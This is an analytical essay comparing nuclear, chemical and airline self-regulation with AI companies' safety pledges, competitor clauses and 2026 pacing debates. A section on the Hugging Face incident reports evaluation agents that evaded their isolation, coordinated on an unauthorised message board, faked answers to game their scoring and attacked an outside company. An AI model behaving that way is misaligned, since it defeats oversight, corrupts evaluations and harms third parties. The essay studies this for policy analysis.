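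King and Lenox tested whether the programme worked by comparing members with non-members. American factories that handle large amounts of toxic chemicals must report their emissions to the Environmental Protection Agency, and they used these reports for 3,606 plants, belonging to about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. Of those companies, 130 belonged to Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its danger, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its size and branch of the industry, and scored it by how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

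The companies that joined were larger and better known than the others, and they polluted more than their size and branch would predict. Joining did not make them clean up faster. Between 1990 and 1996, members improved by 0.045 a year less than similar non-members, on a scale where the standard deviation between companies was 0.8. King and Lenox also found that after the programme began, the yearly rate of reduction in total emissions rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and by about 2 among members. Among individual plants, the figures were 13 and 6.

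The evidence that membership made companies worse is weak. When King and Lenox compared each company only with its own past, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant, in part because few companies joined or left during those years. Their models explained little of the variation in how fast companies improved. Members might also have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more carefully. There is stronger evidence that membership brought no benefit, because none of these comparisons showed members improving faster than non-members. The industry's total emissions, weighted by danger, fell by nearly half over the period, so members could truthfully advertise large cuts that they would probably have made anyway.

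Economists later matched members' plants with similar plants owned by non-members, using data from 1988 to 2001. They found that membership raised a plant's pollution, again weighted by danger, by about 16%, a larger effect in the same direction.

### What changed with outside certification

In 2002 the association replaced its codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme that outsiders would verify, according to The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005 every member also had to get a certificate from an outside auditor. King, citing a federal report, later wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that his research with Lenox had helped Responsible Care "achieve its promise".

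Later studies do not support this. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that compulsory certification had no discernible effect, on average, on the emissions of members' plants. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) covered 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant change in the likelihood or severity of accidents. Because accidents are rare, the second study could have missed a modest improvement. This is less likely in the first study, because plants emit chemicals every year.

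Certification may have failed because auditors checked whether a company kept good records, held the right meetings and met its targets, but not whether those targets were hard to meet. An AI company could likewise pass an audit of its safety procedures while its models became more dangerous.

### Shared fate, visible work and penalties

Both industries partly met the condition that the goal be joint, since no company could protect its reputation alone. But the companies' fates were much less closely tied in chemicals. With about 1,500 companies in the industry, one company's cuts in pollution hardly affected public opinion. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, notes that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails, which gives each company a reason to leave the effort to others. The chemical companies also mainly wanted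 to improve their image, and a trade association can do some of that with publicity, whereas publicity could not have saved the nuclear industry from the consequences of a second meltdown.

The two programmes differed even more in how much companies could see of each other's work. An INPO reviewer from one utility can inspect a rival's valves and watch its operators, while members of Responsible Care saw only what other companies chose to tell them. King and Lenox argue that Responsible Care could hide bad performers by making all members look alike to outsiders.

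The psychological research almost entirely leaves out penalties. The boys at Robbers Cave hardly needed them, since they could see who was helping and all wanted lunch, but a chemical company that skimps on safety saves money. The Criminology Research Council's *Policing pollution*, an Australian study of Responsible Care, suggests that most companies may follow a code voluntarily only if someone forces the few free riders to comply. The pledges in Han and colleagues' simulations also needed a penalty to work.

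Claims Journal (2010) attributes INPO's success to private peer review and the involvement of top executives rather than to penalties. It quotes Michael Morris, chairman of the utility American Electric Power, who called chief executives' involvement "the key". Executives have an obvious interest in that explanation, although it fits INPO's record of never suspending a member. But a penalty can also work without anyone using it. King and Lenox report that Rees called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". An executive who knows that the regulator could close the plant may listen more carefully to a critical colleague.

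Certification after 2005 added outside checks to the chemical industry's programme but, as far as the published studies show, no threat comparable to the one behind INPO. The results suggest that checks are not enough without penalties, though the auditors' focus on management systems could explain them just as well. These are only two industries, and they differed in many other ways, so nobody can say how much of INPO's success came from penalties.

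According to King and Lenox, antitrust rules also often restrict the penalties that competitors can collectively impose on one another. INPO leaves the costliest penalties to the insurer and the NRC. The AI industry's planned standards body, which is modeled on a financial regulator, would need some equivalent of these outside enforcers.

### Utilities that hardly competed

Most of the utilities that founded INPO served their own regions and did not compete for the same customers, so INPO is weak evidence that a shared danger can restrain companies that are racing each other. Ellis lists this lack of competition among the reasons other industries have found INPO hard to copy, along with the utilities' nearly identical reactor technology and lack of trade secrets. AI developers do have trade secrets, and a method for controlling a model may also help make it more capable.

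After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a presidential commission wanted oil companies to set up their own version of INPO. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* quotes the commission's argument that utilities had created INPO out of industry self-interest, and that the spill had put the whole oil industry's reputation at risk as well. In 2015, Ellis still listed oil and gas among the industries that had "explored the possibility" of doing so.

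Sales of American nuclear reactors later provided a partial test of whether competition undermines safety. By 2011, public utilities had sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent companies that sell power at market prices, according to *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2011). Some policymakers had feared that companies chasing profits would neglect safety. In an article for LSE (2014), Hausman compared the sold reactors with the others, counting fires, events that could have started an accident, and serious enforcement actions by the regulator. She found no sign that safety got worse after the sales, though such events are so rare that her estimates are imprecise. Earlier research had found that the sold plants produced much more electricity.

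This is encouraging, but competition between power plants is unlike a race. A plant owner who makes more electricity sells it at roughly the same price as everyone else and does not drive other plants out of the market. Safety also mostly helps a plant's profits, because an accident or a forced shutdown stops its income, whereas an AI developer may gain customers by skipping testing.

### The airline comparison

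Airlines do compete for the same customers. On 15 September 2026, OpenAI's head of global policy, Chris Lehane, cited them as a precedent for the safety talks OpenAI had been holding with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. He said the companies did not need an antitrust waiver to coordinate on safety, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

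In 1997 airlines, unions and government agencies formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team. Gizmodo's *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation* explains that the group, which includes the Federal Aviation Administration and NASA, decided early on that airlines would not compete over safety. Members share safety data and search it, along with problem reports, for hazards that could lead to a crash. Pooling helps because crashes are rare, so one airline's records may hold too few warnings to reveal a pattern. Airlines also share an interest in passengers believing that flying is safe.

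Lehane's comparison is therefore good evidence that fierce competitors can share information about dangers. AI companies could do the same with reports of their models behaving dangerously. But an airline loses little by sharing, since it can report a faulty part and still fly as many passengers as before. The aviation group is not a precedent for competitors agreeing to hold back their main product, which pacing would require. Its members also included, from the start, a regulator that can ground aircraft.

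The airlines' rule against competing over safety is also the opposite of Amodei's "race to the top". Gizmodo points out that airlines do not advertise themselves as safer than their rivals. A developer that gains business from its reputation for safety has some reason to keep its best safety methods to itself.

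## Joint safety pledges from 2023 to early 2026

The nuclear, chemical and airline companies pooled some of their safety work, but none of them offered to stop competing. OpenAI did in its 2018 Charter, where it promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-minded project that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. AI companies have promised much less since then, and by 2025 several had reserved the right to relax their safeguards if a rival was careless.

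### OpenAI's promise to step aside

OpenAI feared that a race in the last stage before AGI would leave no time for precautions. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. It planned to settle the details of its promise in case-by-case agreements, but said a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that another project would succeed within two years. In Armstrong's model, the leader could take its time if a second team dropped out.

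This promise comes closer to a superordinate goal than most company statements do. OpenAI wrote that it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped someone else build safe AGI, which puts the goal above winning. But the goal is not joint in Sherif's sense, because a project with a better-than-even chance of reaching AGI presumably doesn't need OpenAI's help. It might only need OpenAI to stop competing. The promise therefore relates mostly to another of the seven conditions, the suspension of the contest.

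OpenAI would also be the only judge of whether a project was "value-aligned", how good its chances were and whether it was really ahead. A company that is a few months behind can nearly always believe that its next model will restore its lead. Anthropic would be the obvious candidate today, since its model leads the rankings and it presents itself as the careful company, yet OpenAI still competes with it. This does not break the promise, because a company can lead the rankings without being close to AGI.

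OpenAI still cited the clause in a later post, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, as one way it had aligned its incentives with a good outcome. But Sam Altman left the clause out of *Our principles*, published in April 2026, and Euronews (2026) took this to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside. Altman wrote that he expected periods when OpenAI would need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. He added that "No AI lab can ensure a good future alone", which is closer to Sherif's idea of a joint goal than anything in the Charter, but he committed OpenAI to nothing specific. The Charter, including the clause, was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026. Altman promised to be transparent about changes to the company's principles, but he did not explain whether the clause still applied.

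According to Euronews, Altman also wrote on his blog that month that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that makes people do crazy things, and that the answer is to share the technology so widely that nobody has the ring. This would end the contest for sole control of AGI, but it gives developers no reason to slow down, because sharing a model widely also means selling more of it.

### What the companies promised in 2023 and 2024

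In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Cohere, signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

Most of the commitments, which the White House published in *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), were things a company could do by itself. Each signatory promised to:

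- have its own staff and outsiders attack its models to find dangerous weaknesses, a practice known as red-teaming
- protect its unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- help users recognise AI-generated images and sound
- publish its models' abilities and limits
- study harms to society
- build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change

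Only the remaining commitment was mainly joint. The companies agreed to set up or join a forum to develop shared safety standards and exchange information about emerging dangers and attempts to get around safeguards. Airlines share information in much the same way and give up little by doing so. The companies also promised to work together on a common way to tell AI-generated images and sound from human-made ones. None of the eight commitments involved slowing down.

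The Seoul commitments were more demanding. On 21 May 2024, at a summit co-hosted by Britain and South Korea, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists France's Mistral, the Emirati company G42, South Korea's Naver and Samsung, and China's Zhipu among the signatories, alongside the big American firms. Each company promised to publish a safety framework explaining how it would measure severe risks and what it would do about them. Total Telecom's *UK puts AI safety in the spotlight at the AI Seoul Summit* reports that each also promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not mitigate.

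A company that kept the second promise would sometimes have to stop, which no signatory of the White House commitments had agreed to do. But although the 16 companies made the promise together, they did not make it to one another. They set no common threshold for danger and made no arrangement to inspect one another or to respond if one of them broke the promise.

### How well they kept their promises

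Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no tests, such as whether a company reports its models' limitations. They gave each of the 16 signatories a point for every test it passed, judging by the documents it had made public by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

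The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body, scored highest. Membership may have raised their scores, but all six were also large developers that had signed in the first round.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. These scores probably understate their security, because companies have good reasons not to describe their defences in public, and some of the signatories barely develop models. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, obliged them to publish anything. But rivals cannot be reassured by safeguards they cannot see. Nobody monitored compliance, so Wang and colleagues could not tell whether companies had changed their behaviour or were already doing what they had pledged before they signed.

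The Seoul promise to publish a framework is easier to check. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks in December 2025, 19 months after the summit (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025). Four more companies had signed by then, so twelve of the 20 signatories had kept the promise. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025) name six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. The other two signatories, IBM and Samsung, are also missing from METR's count.

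The frameworks were due by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their first ones that month. xAI had only a draft by then and released its final version in August. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks before they signed, DeepMind by four days, so the Seoul promise cannot explain theirs. It may well explain some of the others, since so many appeared just before the deadline.

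Stelling and colleagues, who work with the nonprofit SaferAI, also scored the twelve frameworks for completeness. They rated each one from 0 to 100% on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Google DeepMind scored 20% and xAI 16%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice among its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so much of the shortfall comes from companies not adopting practices that a competitor had already written down.

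Low scores are unsurprising when a young industry has to meet standards that other industries developed over decades, and a company may do more or less than it puts in writing. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which came third. But some of the weakest scores were on matters rivals would need to know about. All twelve companies scored zero for promising to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. The median score for safeguards against losing control of a model was 6%.

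Companies also weakened some commitments when they revised their frameworks. In its February 2025 draft, xAI promised to have outsiders test its safeguards, but in the final version in August it said only that it "may" give outside testers unredacted versions of its publications. xAI also removed the draft's specific capability thresholds. Between the two versions, it released Grok 4, which exceeded those thresholds on tests of hacking ability. Google DeepMind named three internal councils to oversee its framework, then replaced them in the next version with an "appropriate governance function". Neither company gave a clear justification.

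California now fines large developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own frameworks, although Stelling and colleagues note that the law leaves it unclear what counts as a violation. OpenAI, whose annualised revenue was roughly $50 billion in November 2026, takes in $1 million in about eleven minutes. A larger fine would encourage companies to avoid it by promising less.

### How a competitor clause works

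A competitor clause lets a developer relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model without them. OpenAI added one to its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. The clause applies when another developer builds or releases a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" this. It can then lower the safeguards it requires for that type of danger, but only if it judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer", and share information to prove that they are.

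Suppose, using invented numbers, that OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of requests for help with a biological weapon, and a rival releases an equally capable model that stops 60%. If the other conditions held, OpenAI could drop to 70%, but not to 60%. If two companies both followed this rule, neither could start a decline, because each could weaken its safeguards only if they stayed stronger than the other's. A third company that ignored the rule could start one, and the other two could then lower their safeguards to just above its level.

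Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with frameworks compared their own risks with those of other companies' models. They traced how the frameworks' clauses on competitors changed from version to version. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, allowed an exception to its commitments only in an "extreme emergency", and only after consulting governments. Anthropic broadened the exception in October 2024, Google DeepMind adopted a similar idea in February 2025, and OpenAI followed in April, so the three leading companies all adopted this way of loosening their commitments within about six months. Amodei's "race to the top" depends on companies copying each other's safety practices, but they may copy the escape clauses just as readily.

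| | When it applies | What the company may do | What it promises in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | A rival passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Lower its own required safeguards | To acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival builds or releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards | Lower its safeguards for that type of danger | To announce the change, stay more protective than the rival and share information that proves it |
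| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards | Count the risk that its own release adds as probably low | Nothing specific |

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is the loosest of the three. It lets DeepMind secure its model weights only as well as others secure similar models, whereas OpenAI promised to do better than the rival. It is stricter about models that could automate AI research, because rivals are not among the factors it lists for judging safeguards on how people use those models. It also explains most clearly why rivals matter, calling AI safety "a global public good" and stating that some safeguards protect society only if every relevant company adopts them. DeepMind's description of those safeguards almost exactly matches Sherif's definition of a joint goal.

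Williams and colleagues accept that the reasoning behind the clauses has some appeal, since one company's strict safeguards may achieve little if a terrorist can simply use another company's model. But a company that wants to rely on a clause has to get three judgements right, and each is hard:

1. **Is the rival's model really that dangerous?** Companies struggle to answer this even about their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not determined whether the model had definitely passed its threshold.
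2. **Are the rival's safeguards really weaker?** Many safeguards are invisible from outside, and companies keep some of them secret.
3. **Would relaxing add little to the total risk?** The answer depends on the danger. Harm to users' mental health grows with the number of people who use an unsafe model. If each of two models has a 1% chance of escaping control, releasing both roughly doubles the risk.

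The third judgement depends on whether a second reckless company adds to the danger, and the game theory models differed on this. If it does, the argument for relaxing fails no matter how careless the rival is.

Williams and colleagues also warn that safety could erode slowly as many companies each accept a small increase in risk and nobody adds up the total. Meta's February 2025 framework has a similar gap because it treats a model as critically dangerous only if a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model". Once two companies have released models that could enable the same attack, neither model meets that definition.

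### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic combined its competitor clause with a promise to pause training. In 2023 it wrote that its policy required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic dropped this commitment in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February.

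The new policy separates what Anthropic will do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It adds nonbinding public safety goals, on which Anthropic will grade itself, and a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Anthropic still commits to delaying development in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. Anthropic does not promise to delay if a close rival is careless about safety.

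The second situation may be rare. If Anthropic has four such rivals and each independently has an 80% chance of making a strong enough case, all four will do so only about 41% of the time. Anthropic would also need strong evidence that they had.

Anthropic's main reason for the change was that catastrophic risk depends on several developers. It argued that if one paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. It conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen". Anthropic (2026) also said that its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but longer laboratory studies gave unclear results and finished only after more powerful models had arrived. The company added that the federal government had shown little interest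 in safety rules, and that some of the security the old policy would eventually have required was beyond any single company. RAND had judged the highest level of security "currently not possible".

One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some concluded no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. He also asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic could not keep.

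Anthropic's argument leaves out how withdrawing its promise to pause affects rivals. A public promise to pause gives them some reason to expect restraint, and in a stag hunt that expectation can decide whether they hold back too. When the company best known for the promise withdraws it, rivals have less reason to expect restraint from anyone. But a promise that Anthropic privately expected to break would have misled them. Stelling and colleagues credit Anthropic with explaining its change at length, unlike xAI and Google DeepMind. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought it should. Any company has that freedom, though, and rivals need to know whether Anthropic will use it.

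### Conditional cooperation, or following the least careful rival

On a more charitable reading of these clauses, the companies are sincere conditional cooperators. They want safety, know that no company can achieve it alone, and will not make sacrifices for it if others would undo the benefit. This policy is sensible in a stag hunt, and stating it openly is better than making an unconditional promise that fails once it starts to cost money. OpenAI's duties to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's and to announce any change support this reading, as does Anthropic's commitment to delay if its competitors are careful.

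On the harsher reading, the companies have allowed themselves to follow the least careful developer. That developer need not be a leading one or have signed a pledge. Each company also decides for itself whether the conditions for relaxing its safeguards are met, even though relaxing them would save it money.

A conditional cooperator should also return to its old standard once the rival does. OpenAI's clause lets the company lower its safeguards under certain conditions but doesn't require it to raise them again, and Anthropic's 2025 clause didn't require this either. Anthropic's 2026 policy is better in this respect. The company promises to match careful competitors and to make a significant effort to adopt a rival's better safeguard if it can do so at similar cost, but matching depends on evidence about every close competitor. The harsher reading therefore fits most of the clauses better,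 though this is a judgement about their wording, not about what the companies would do.

The clauses are limited evidence of whether safety is a compelling goal for these companies, because a company that refuses to pause alone may value safety highly and simply believe that a lone pause would not improve it. Safeguards that work whatever rivals do are better evidence. Anthropic introduced its stronger protections against chemical and biological weapons in May 2025 without waiting for other companies, and later called the cost reasonable. Eight days earlier, it had narrowed the matching security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders, arguing that the danger did not warrant it. Anthropic was therefore willing to bear a moderate cost, but none of these cases shows a company giving up its place in the race.

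The evidence is clearer on whether companies can tell how careful their rivals are. Each clause depends on knowing this, but the pledges of 2023 and 2024 included no way to find out. Anthropic admits that in many cases it "will not have enough information" and will have to use its best judgement. If a company under commercial pressure has to guess, it will probably assume its rivals are careless, because that lets it carry on.

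## The Hugging Face incident and the 2026 calls to slow down

Competitor clauses depend on companies judging how careful their rivals are, but a company can lose track of even its own models. During an internal test in July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and OpenAI took about a week to find out. Two months later Amodei cited the incident as one of his two main reasons for slowing AI development, and the heads of three rival companies agreed with him.

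### What the agents did

OpenAI was measuring how well several models could hack. The test contained 898 problems, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without the internet. Some agents that got stuck found ways around both restrictions and set up an unauthorised message board. Of the problems they discussed there, 93% were among the 198 that had never been solved.

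OpenAI asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate the agents' behaviour, and three investigators spent a total of six days at the company (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). According to a summary by one of them, Greenblatt (2026), about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July, and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents worked out within hours how to fake correct answers, then spent days trying to make the fakes look honest. Their most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scoring worked so that they could trick it. OpenAI's scoring didn't check for what worried them, so the attack gained them nothing. Some agents refused to take part.

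The investigators took no payment, but they worked within limits they had agreed with OpenAI. They studied only the agents' behaviour during one week, and did not examine OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its plans to prevent a repeat. The agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, outside the period studied. The findings are therefore good evidence that models can act this way, but not of how well OpenAI handled the incident.

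Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. By OpenAI's own account, it did not discover until 20 July that its agents were responsible. One of its teams had seen an agent using a message board in late May, but the people who dealt with a related fault in early July did not realise what was going on. OpenAI believes the monitoring it has since introduced would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach. If a developer can miss something like this in its own test, its rivals can hardly judge from outside how well it controls its models.

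### One company's failure or a danger to all

Rivals could have used the attack against OpenAI, since they can gain business from a competitor's carelessness. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world and wrote that the risks extended beyond one company, though any company in its position might have said the same.

Other incidents provide better evidence for that view. METR had recently described dozens across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder, and Anthropic had reported similar ones of its own. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that Anthropic's models had also got into outside systems during tests, but only after someone had given them internet access by mistake.

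Many employees seemed to regard the danger as shared. On 28 July, a week after OpenAI admitted responsibility, more than 1,200 people at the leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", according to Fortune (2026). The signers included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. They wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). This fits the idea that people at rival companies can see themselves as one profession. But they asked only for the means to slow down in case that became necessary, so signing did not require their companies to give anything up.

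In August the two leading companies reacted differently, and Anthropic acted as though the incident gave only OpenAI a reason to pause. On 7 August OpenAI said it was slowing the release of its next model, Astra, because it could not rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. On 14 August Anthropic published a report which concluded that its most capable models did not require a pause as long as it followed its safeguards. Four days later, OpenAI disclosed that it had stopped the trial-and-error stage of training on its latest models for two weeks.

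By 12 September, Amodei was writing that every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it. He says AI progress had been accelerating since about the summer. His staff may also have influenced him. A few days earlier, an Anthropic employee had resigned and accused the industry's leaders of "gambling with our lives" (Murphy, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*). OpenAI had lost several senior safety people too, and Andrew Freedman, who runs an AI safety nonprofit, told Axios that more researchers would have left without the pause. Sherif worried about leaders who got too far ahead of their members, but in these companies some members seem to have been ahead of their leaders.

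### Amodei's three steps

Amodei gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI systems now do a growing share of the work of building their successors. This process, called recursive self-improvement, could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. The second is the Hugging Face incident. It did little damage, but he fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents that behaved no better could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

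Most of that loss would fall on people outside the AI companies, so Amodei's argument is strongest for leaders and staff who care about harm to others or expect governments to punish the whole industry after a disaster.

He also argues that developers could make better use of extra time now than in 2023, when campaigners called for a pause. Models were then too weak to reveal much about the dangers, he writes, so nobody could say what developers would do with the time. He compares safety research on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can study, so he thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, the companies also have more reason to slow down, because faster safety research strengthens that incentive in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

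His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, including China.

Amodei thinks a company can take only the first step alone, and he committed Anthropic to it immediately. That step would let outsiders verify a slowdown if the companies agreed on one, but it does not slow anything itself. The agreement is part of the second step, which needs the other companies. Amodei also says pacing would not mean halting training, and that progress "will still seem fast".

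On his account, slowing down is a joint goal in Sherif's sense. However, AP reporters point out in a story carried by ABC News that the leading companies could in theory slow down at any time, and OpenAI had just done so for two weeks. The disagreement is therefore about whether one company slowing down alone would do any good. Anthropic had said in February, when it withdrew its promise to pause, that a lone slowdown would not.

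### What the rivals agreed to

Sam Altman replied the same day, writing, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). He promised that OpenAI would give evaluators the same kind of access, and said that pacing had been a main topic inside the company for weeks. Elon Musk posted "Dario is right" but did not commit SpaceXAI to anything. SpaceXAI trails the leaders, so it would gain if they slowed down and it did not. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also endorsed the argument within hours. But four days later, the AP's description of the plan named only Anthropic and OpenAI as committed to admitting evaluators.

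Two days after the essay, Altman explained what he meant by pacing, which was less than Amodei had asked for. He wrote that pacing did not mean stopping, and he did not adopt Amodei's request for an antitrust waiver. Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman* that OpenAI now writes "explicit safety cases" before any training run that it expects to increase capability significantly. A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that something is safe enough to go ahead. Altman said the industry's older safety frameworks had mostly covered the release of finished models and missed what happens during development, which is when the Hugging Face attack took place.

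This change is sensible and could delay a dangerous run. But OpenAI writes the case for its own training run and can have a careful argument ready on time. A company could therefore satisfy Altman's version without slowing down, whereas Amodei's second step would limit how fast AI advances.

President Trump objected most loudly. On 14 September he belittled the companies' push in a series of posts and called fears about AI "a hoax", according to Claims Journal, but at the end of the month he signed an accord on voluntary safety measures with several AI companies. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta also objected, although his company's chief scientist had signed the July statement. So did Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips to most of the competitors. Meta's refusal matters more for pacing, because a large developer that does not slow down gives the others a reason not to slow down either.

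### The antitrust problem

A company may lawfully decide to slow down by itself, but antitrust law makes it risky to agree with a rival to do so, even if both sincerely want to. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, America's main competition law, bans agreements between competitors that restrain trade, and an agreement to improve products more slowly looks like one. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for agreeing to hold back anti-pollution devices, and they settled. Concern for safety does not excuse such an agreement. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, which the society had defended by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work.

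Amodei therefore asked the US government for a narrow waiver. Governments would only have to permit the companies' safety talks, not join them. A US waiver would not protect the companies everywhere. Constantin notes that the European Union abolished individual exemptions of this kind in 2004, and that its only comparable protection for agreements on standards covers sustainability.

OpenAI saw no need to wait, and by mid-September it was holding the safety talks with Anthropic and Google that Chris Lehane likened to the airlines' cooperation. OpenAI and Amodei may have had different kinds of coordination in mind. Exchanging warnings about dangerous behaviour by models is close to what airlines do legally, while an agreement on training speed is much closer to what the carmakers did. Amodei wrote only that "some forms of coordination" were legally difficult.

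On 18 September four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they accuse the companies of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products, and that they want triple damages and a court order to end the alleged agreement. They rely on the executives' public statements, not on leaked emails or secret witnesses, and treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. They argue that Amodei's request for a waiver shows that the companies knew the legal risk, and that Altman's decision not to wait for one shows that they meant to go ahead anyway. They do not claim that the safety concerns are fake.

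The case has weaknesses. Praising a rival's essay is not a deal with him, and private plaintiffs must show that the agreement harmed them. The companies' best defence may be that they kept racing. Three of the leading developers released new flagship models that autumn, so subscribers will find it hard to prove that they received worse products.

Even a weak lawsuit can make rivals more cautious about what they say to each other. Public promises are an easy way for companies to reassure each other that they will hold back. The plaintiffs are now using such promises as evidence, so company lawyers will probably advise executives to make fewer of them.

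Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to steal data. As Claims Journal describes it, the bill does not mention agreements on speed. It would make airline-style cooperation safer but would not advance Amodei's second step.

Critics of the industry distrust the request for an antitrust exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call it a ruse and suggest how to structure safety talks without an exemption. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, consulted antitrust specialists for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would help companies share information, but it would be less useful to those that want to agree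 on how fast to develop AI, because it doesn't stop private plaintiffs from suing.

A limit set by Congress would mostly avoid the problem, since companies obeying a law are not making a deal with each other. Amodei moved in that direction in November.

### What the companies did

The clearest slowdowns in 2026 came in August, before the rivals had agreed on anything, and they were all OpenAI's.

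| Date in 2026 | Event | Did it slow development? |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI slows the release of Astra | Yes, by an unknown amount |
| 14 August | Anthropic concludes that it does not need to pause | No |
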